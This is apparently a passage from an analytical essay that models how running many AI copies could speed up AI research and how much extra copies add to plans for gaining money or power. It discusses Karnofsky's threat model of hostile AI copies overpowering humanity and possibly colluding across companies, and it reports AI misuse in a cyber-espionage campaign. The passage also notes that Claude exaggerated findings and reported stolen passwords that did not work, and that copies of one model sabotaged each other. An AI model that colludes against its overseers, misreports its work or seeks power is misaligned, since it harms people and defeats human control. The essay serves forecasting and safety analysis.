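The final figure is above 1, but by much less than the size of most of the adjustments. For the first step, Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of 2, between the 1.7 suggested by toy experiments with AI models and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. If they had chosen 1.7 and kept the later steps the same, r would be about 1.0. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which seems fair given how little we know.

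### How big would the first jump be?

Even if r turned out to be below 1, the arrival of so many researchers would speed research up for a while. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able copies that each think 30 times as fast. They assume that research also needs computing power for experiments, which stays fixed, and that this halves the exponent on labour. The first increase then multiplies the speed of software progress by

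30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 2.8

and the second by

30^0.5 = 5.5

because faster thinking doesn't incur the parallel penalty. Together they make progress about 15 times as fast. If the company instead used all its capacity to run 900 copies per researcher at human speed, the same formula would give only 7.7.

Davidson and Houlden also made estimates using surveys and other methods, mostly between 5 and 28 times. They settled on a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easiest improvements. Their simulations give about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

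### A company with too few researchers

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland approach the first jump from the opposite direction. They compare three imaginary companies that have the same total computing power but different amounts of time and staff.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
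| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All like today's median | Like today's leading companies | All like the world's 100 best |
| Total computing power (years of one H100 chip) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's fifty years represent a single year in which its AI researchers think fifty times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland expect that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. They argue that if you agree that fewer, slower and weaker researchers would slow progress this much, you should expect more, faster and better ones to speed it up by a similar amount. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

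They allow for a penalty that gets worse with size. NormalCorp has 5 times SlowCorp's staff, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's. The two steps have about the same effect if λ is 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3.

Most of the expected gain therefore comes from speed and quality. If we halve the exponents to allow for limited computing power, as Davidson and Houlden do, thinking 50 times as fast speeds up progress by a factor of about 7, while the additional staff contribute a factor of only 1.8. Showing that extra copies would mostly duplicate work would not refute this argument.

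A better objection is that adding researchers may not speed up research as much as removing them would slow it down. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of wheat, which needs both land and water. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps. They doubt that AI research is close to the point where more of one input hardly helps, because the computing power available to it grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years and kept being useful. One commenter replies that progress may depend on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, and that this number hardly grew. If researchers had experimented only on models as small as GPT-2, they might never have discovered how to make models use tools or reason at length.

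The thought experiment is useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent, but it can't establish the factor of 20. Nobody has seen a company like SlowCorp, so the guess about how badly it would do needs as much support as the guess about AutomatedCorp.

### Is there a limit to how many researchers can be useful?

In the standard formula, enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in however little time. Trammell thinks this is implausible and adds a second input, *parallelization technology*, which is the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results. Effective effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them.

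In a simple model, current methods can use only a fixed number of researchers at once. If that number is 100,000 and a company runs a million copies, the other 900,000 add nothing until somebody finds a better way to organise the work. The company could not get round this limit by buying enough chips to run every possible experiment at once. Even if each weight were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions, and light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a store that held them all.

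Whether progress accelerates now also depends on how fast P grows. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.45, so r is 1.33 and the standard model predicts an explosion. If P is the scarcer input and rises in proportion to A^θ, the growth rate is proportional to A^(0.6θ − 0.45). It increases only if θ is above 0.75, which means that each doubling of software quality has to raise P by more than 68%. With these invented numbers, Trammell's three cases look like this:

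| Rise in P when software quality doubles | What happens |
|---|---|
| 100% or more | An explosion, as in the standard model |
| Between 68% and 100% | An explosion, but a slower one |
| 68% | Faster growth than before, but no continuing acceleration |

Trammell expects that automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion, but argues that we can't tell from historical estimates of r whether or when it will. Research has usually been held back more by a shortage of researchers than by a shortage of ways to use them, so the historical record contains little information about the limit on how much adding researchers can speed up research.

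Chan, Davidson, Eth and their colleagues accept that the standard model breaks down at the extreme, where infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in finite time. They add that economists have tested it on growth rates of a few percent a year. But this doesn't show that millions of copies would reach the ceiling, and Trammell doesn't estimate P or how fast it grows. The large deployments suggest that P can rise quickly at first. Cursor, for example, got hundreds of agents working at once by reorganising them. It is much less clear whether similar improvements could continue up to millions of agents.

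*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that routine work such as tuning and testing can run in parallel, but that new architectures and theories depend on a series of insights that extra agents can't speed up. A system that thinks a hundred times as fast could still fit a year of such insights into a few days. The claim about extra agents comes from a theoretical model and, like Soares's argument, seems too strong because extra agents can at least try more lines of thought.

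### Can thinking replace experiments?

Many sceptics of an intelligence explosion worry more about running out of computing power for experiments than about copies getting in each other's way. Their case depends on how easily research labour can substitute for computing power, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher σ is, the more easily extra of one can make up for a lack of the other.

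If labour L and computing power C start at 1 and are equally important, the usual formula for research effort is

(½L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½C^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of L × C. The table shows what happens when labour grows but computing power stays fixed, before any penalty for working in parallel.

| Increase in labour | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2 |
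|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 times | 1,000 times | 250,500 times |

If σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, which is twice the starting level in this example. Once effort reaches the ceiling, more copies can't offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so progress slows. At that point, changing λ from 0.4 to 0.7 makes almost no difference. Davidson and Houlden assume σ equals 1, the lowest value that avoids this ceiling.

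Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. If labour and computing power substitute well, a company should buy much more computing power when it gets cheaper relative to researchers. Computing power did get cheaper, and the companies bought far more of it, which gave a σ of about 2.6. But the largest models also grew, so experiments at their scale became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, σ was about zero. The first estimate readily allows an explosion, while the second almost rules one out. Much of the underlying data was guesswork, so neither estimate is reliable, but the contrast shows that the disagreement is about whether to count raw computing power or large experiments.

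Eth and Davidson give several reasons why experiments might not have to grow with the largest models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Better software reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. Abundant researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, choose more informative experiments and stop them as soon as the answer is clear. Whitfill and Wu's second measure already accounts for the savings from better software, because the same improvements let developers make the largest models more ambitious. The other reasons are stronger, but nobody knows how far careful thought can reduce the need for large tests.

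Fixed computing power also casts doubt on the estimates of r. If computing power had grown as fast as the number of researchers and contributed as much to progress, labour would account for only half of that progress. The estimate of 1.9 for language models would fall to 0.95, just below the threshold.

Training takes time as well as chips, and the largest runs can last three months or more. Eth and Davidson argue that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut its run to a third of the length and still put ten times as much effective computing power into the new model. Long runs would then delay an explosion but not prevent it, as long as the company kept finding such gains.

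*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by Benjamin Jones, identifies three factors that determine how much AI speeds up any field: the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. More copies raise productivity on the tasks AI can already do, so their value depends on the other two factors.

### What has happened so far?

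AI already does much of the work at the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, in which AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with only general direction from people in March 2026, and 26% by August. These figures show that AI is replacing human labour, but they don't measure how much faster research is going, or how much of any change comes from running more copies rather than from better models, faster models or more chips.

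Chan and colleagues think the gains are not yet large enough to trigger an explosion but are probably getting close. They want companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. These figures would help show how far labour can replace computing power.

Tadepalli uses recent data in a model that treats the quality and number of researchers separately. The standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and AI has to improve in two ways. Greater *efficiency* lets the same chips do more of the work that AI can already do, which is much like adding copies. Greater *capability* lets AI perform tasks that only humans could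 do before.

An explosion needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, tasks that only humans can do hold up research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns is 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of 1, but only 1.07 for efficiency. When Tadepalli varied the inputs at random within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. The model leaves out computing power for experiments and training, so this figure isn't a forecast. But these estimates suggest that growth in the number of copies may be a weaker part of the feedback loop than growth in their ability. Better data on how fast efficiency is improving would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on all the other inputs combined.

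### A test with more and more agents

Trammell proposes directly measuring how the number of AI agents affects progress. Researchers would give increasingly large teams of agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure how much progress each team makes in a fixed period. Every team would start from the same program, so the larger teams would not face harder problems just because earlier researchers had solved the easy ones. This would separate λ from β, which historical data can't do.

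Suppose 10 agents need 40 hours to cut the training time by a fifth, 100 agents need 16 hours and 1,000 agents need 13. Going from 10 to 100 agents makes the work 2.5 times as fast, which gives a λ of 0.4. Going from 100 to 1,000 makes it only 1.2 times as fast, which gives a λ of about 0.09. This drop would be evidence of Trammell's ceiling. The researchers could then improve the tools for coordinating agents and repeat the test to see how far the ceiling moves.

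Zhan and colleagues' experiment on rebuilding programs had a similar design, but NanoGPT would be closer to real research. However, its experiments are small and cheap to run, so a good result would not show that a thousand agents could share the computing power needed for tests on the largest models.

Past improvements to NanoGPT could provide evidence without anyone having to run new agents. If each improvement works equally well without the others, different researchers could have found them all at the same time. If the later ones help only when combined with the earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order.

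## How much would extra copies add to plans for gaining money or power?

Many copies could also earn money, break into computer systems, or compete with companies and governments. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no more capable than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He assumes they are hostile and considers only whether they would win.

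### Three hundred million copies

Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. The computing power used to train it could then run a great many copies. Based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the system takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 10^30 operations would run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of work.

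The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money to buy more chips and to find ways to run more copies on each chip, which could increase their number to billions.

Both inputs now look too high. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so a copy writing 100 tokens a second would need between 10^13 and 6 × 10^13 operations a second. At that rate, the computing power for a training run of 10^26 operations would support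 only about 50,000 to 300,000 copies for a year.

But a leading company now has many more chips than one such training run needs. In 2025, the chips that OpenAI used for running models could do 10^26 operations in about ten days. Epoch AI based its estimate of 7 million digital workers on those chips, and OpenAI has bought more since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's total at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier. If 44% of them still ran models, as the earlier estimate assumed, the same method would give about 11 million workers.

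The number of copies a company can run at once could rise or fall. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if models perform better by using more computing power on each request, a company can run fewer copies at once. But AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects that by the end of 2027, a leading company will be able to use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, which is as much thinking as 50 million people do.

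### From headcount to power

Karnofsky's argument would still hold with far fewer AI copies, but it depends on a large number of copies having a lot of power. In reply to one objection, he writes, "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." This treats 300 million copies as worth about as much as 300 million skilled people, and assumes that their combined output keeps growing as their number grows.

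For an economy, the assumption is reasonable up to a point, because most people do separate jobs. Epoch AI makes the same assumption in its formula for the output of AI copies, but sets aside the effect on prices, which matters to anyone trying to get rich. If a million copies offer to translate contracts, the price of translation falls. Karnofsky also suggests that copies could make money by trading, but as they buy an underpriced share, its price rises until it is no longer a bargain.

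How much extra copies add to a plan depends mainly on how it divides:

| Plan | What extra copies can do | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Contacting possible customers | Contact more of them | Good prospects run out |
| Breaking into many computer systems | Attack more systems | Easy targets run out |
| One negotiation | Prepare more thoroughly | The other side takes time to reply |
| One reputation | Serve more customers | Trust takes time, and any copy can damage it |
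| One product launch | Prepare sooner | Customers need time to try the product |
| A contest with an active opponent | Outwork the opponent | The opponent can add copies too |

### Plans with many separate targets

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes two kinds of attack on internet users. A scalable attack, such as a fraudulent email, costs almost the same however many people receive it. A targeted attack takes work on each victim, so the attacker reaches far fewer people and must choose victims worth more than average. AI copies make targeted attacks more scalable, because an attacker can assign a copy to each victim and pay much less for the work than a human expert would charge.

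Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group's software split each attack into small tasks for separate agents and kept a separate context for each target, so work on one target didn't have to wait for work on another. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

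The group broke into only a handful of its 30 targets. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. If people must do 10–20% of the work on every target, a group with a fixed staff can attack at most five to ten times as many targets as it could without AI, however many copies it runs. The limit may be higher for some stages. In one example, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude one to four hours.

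*AI-Augmented Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Across 55 Countries* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports that in early 2026 a Russian-speaking attacker used commercial AI tools to get into over 600 network security devices in less than six weeks. The attacker reached so many by looking for easy targets, devices with weak passwords and an administration page open to the internet, and had little success against well-protected systems. More copies of the AI would have found more weak passwords, but they wouldn't have made the attacker any better at getting into well-protected systems.

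Gains also shrink before the targets run out, because a sensible owner starts with the best ones. Suppose a firm has 50,000 potential customers for its software, and 4% of the 5,000 most promising will buy it, compared with 0.5% of the rest. If each copy contacts 500 businesses, ten copies make 200 sales and a hundred copies make 425. A thousand copies also make 425, unless the firm finds something else to sell. Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that criminals face a similar constraint, because they must profit on average and so need a cheap way to find victims worth attacking.

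Job applicants compete for the same jobs, even though each application looks like a separate target to the person sending it. If everyone sends twice as many applications for the same number of jobs, each application is half as likely to succeed. The Star's *AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025) reports that applications on LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year, partly because of AI tools. One advertisement drew 400 applications in 12 hours and over 1,200 within days, and the recruiter was still narrowing them down three months later.

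The applications may also become less informative. A recruitment specialist told Fortune (2025) that AI tools produce similar-sounding letters and résumés, so applicants who use them to stand out end up blending in. An applicant with a thousand copies of an AI would have gained a lot before other people had such tools, but would gain much less now.

### Plans with one target

Suppose a company wants to buy a rival. It needs 20 days to study the rival's business and then spends 40 days waiting for replies to its offers. A thousand copies might cut the study to one day, which shortens the process from 60 days to 41. They could also draft a thousand opening offers, but the company can send only one. Better preparation might still save it a lot of money, though the thousandth copy is unlikely to notice much that the first hundred missed.

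Extra copies can damage a firm's reputation. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an embarrassing public mistake on any day, a firm with one copy should expect one such mistake about every 27 years, while a firm with a thousand copies should expect one every ten days. The larger firm also serves more customers, who may forgive a few mistakes, but extra copies don't shorten the time it needs to build a long record of reliable service.

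Copies can write the software and advertisements for a product launch in parallel, and test many versions of both beforehand. But customers still take just as long to try the product and tell their friends about it.

These limits apply to each plan separately, and the owner of a million copies can spread them across many plans. The owner can negotiate with a thousand companies instead of one, or launch a hundred products and keep the few that sell. This is a good defense of Karnofsky's argument when a group wants money, since the group can choose plans that are easy to divide among copies. Spreading copies out helps less when a group needs one particular thing, such as the support of a certain government.

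### Contests with active opponents

A simple formula for contests gives each side a chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort. If two sides run 1,000 equally useful copies each, both have a 50% chance. If one side doubles its copies, its chance rises to 67%. If the other side then doubles its copies too, each side's chance returns to 50%, but each pays twice as much to run its copies.

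*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) applies a more detailed version to cyberattacks. AI makes attacks stronger, and it also makes existing defences less effective, because attackers can study them and find ways round them. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of success, or odds of one to four. AI that makes the attacker four times as strong raises the chance to 50%. A defender who becomes four times as strong brings it back to 20%. If the attacker's AI then halves the value of the added defences, the chance rises to 29%, and the defender has to double that added investment to get back to 20%.

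Defenders do worse when they must spread their effort thinly across many systems. Bono finds that sharing information can remove this disadvantage. If what a defender learns from an attack on one system applies fully to detecting attacks on the others, the number of systems no longer matters. So communication between the defender's copies is more valuable than the number of copies alone would suggest.

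An increase on both sides doesn't always cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, consider an attacker and a defender who both search the same software for security flaws. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it. If the software has N flaws and each side finds x of them at random, the attacker can expect to have

x × (N − x) / N

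usable flaws. With 100 flaws in total, the numbers are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, when few flaws remain that only the attacker would find. The defender also benefits when both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they probably would if they used copies of the same AI. This analysis assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that defenders fix every flaw they find. In practice, fixing a flaw can mean shutting down a system that people need, so defenders may need to put in far more effort than attackers.

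Some defenders don't respond at all. If the defender in this example still finds only 10 flaws while the attacker finds all 100, the attacker can use 90. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that predictions of a defensive advantage assume that organisations invest in defence. Leading technology companies do, but many others lag behind. Extra copies are therefore most useful against opponents who have none, which is consistent with the attack on the poorly protected network devices.

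No single company has most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. Karnofsky doubts that this division would protect people, because AI systems in different companies might side with one another against their owners, which would add the defenders' copies to the attackers' numbers. But copies of one model have sabotaged each other just because their instructions conflicted, so a shared dislike of human control would not be enough to sustain a worldwide alliance of different models.

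Diminishing returns can also help the smaller side. Suppose one company has 15% of the copies, a united opponent has the other 85%, and, as a simple formula, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effective effort. If effective effort grows in proportion to the number of copies, the company has a 15% chance of winning. If it grows with the number of copies to the power of 0.6, the company's chance is 26%, because the larger side loses more of its effort to duplicated work and coordination.

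### A small advantage in coordination

The headcount of 300 million is therefore a poor measure of power. But human organisations also get less from each worker as they grow, so a group of copies can outperform them even if its output grows much more slowly than its headcount.

In a hypothetical race to develop the same product, one organisation has 10,000 people and the other has 10,000 AI copies, each of which works as well and as fast as one person. The exponent on the number of workers, λ, has an invented value of 0.70 for the people and 0.75 for the copies, which coordinate slightly better. The people need 36 months to develop the product.

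| | People | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Speed compared with one worker | 631 times | 1,000 times |
| Share of proportional output | 6.3% | 10% |
| Months to finish | 36 | 23 |

The copies lose 90% of their potential output and still finish 13 months early. The human organisation would have to grow from 10,000 people to about 19,300 to keep up with them, and 5,400 copies would be enough to match the original 10,000 people. If the first product on the market earns most of the money, the developer that finishes first can also pay for more copies for its next project.

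The copies' lead is smaller if part of the work can't go any faster. If both organisations spend 18 of the 36 months waiting for the same tests, the copies finish in about 29 months instead of 23. If shared blind spots lower the copies' exponent to 0.65, 10,000 copies need 57 months, compared with 36 for the people. The owner would then need about 20,000 copies to match the people, and might pay for them if a copy costs less than half as much as an employee.
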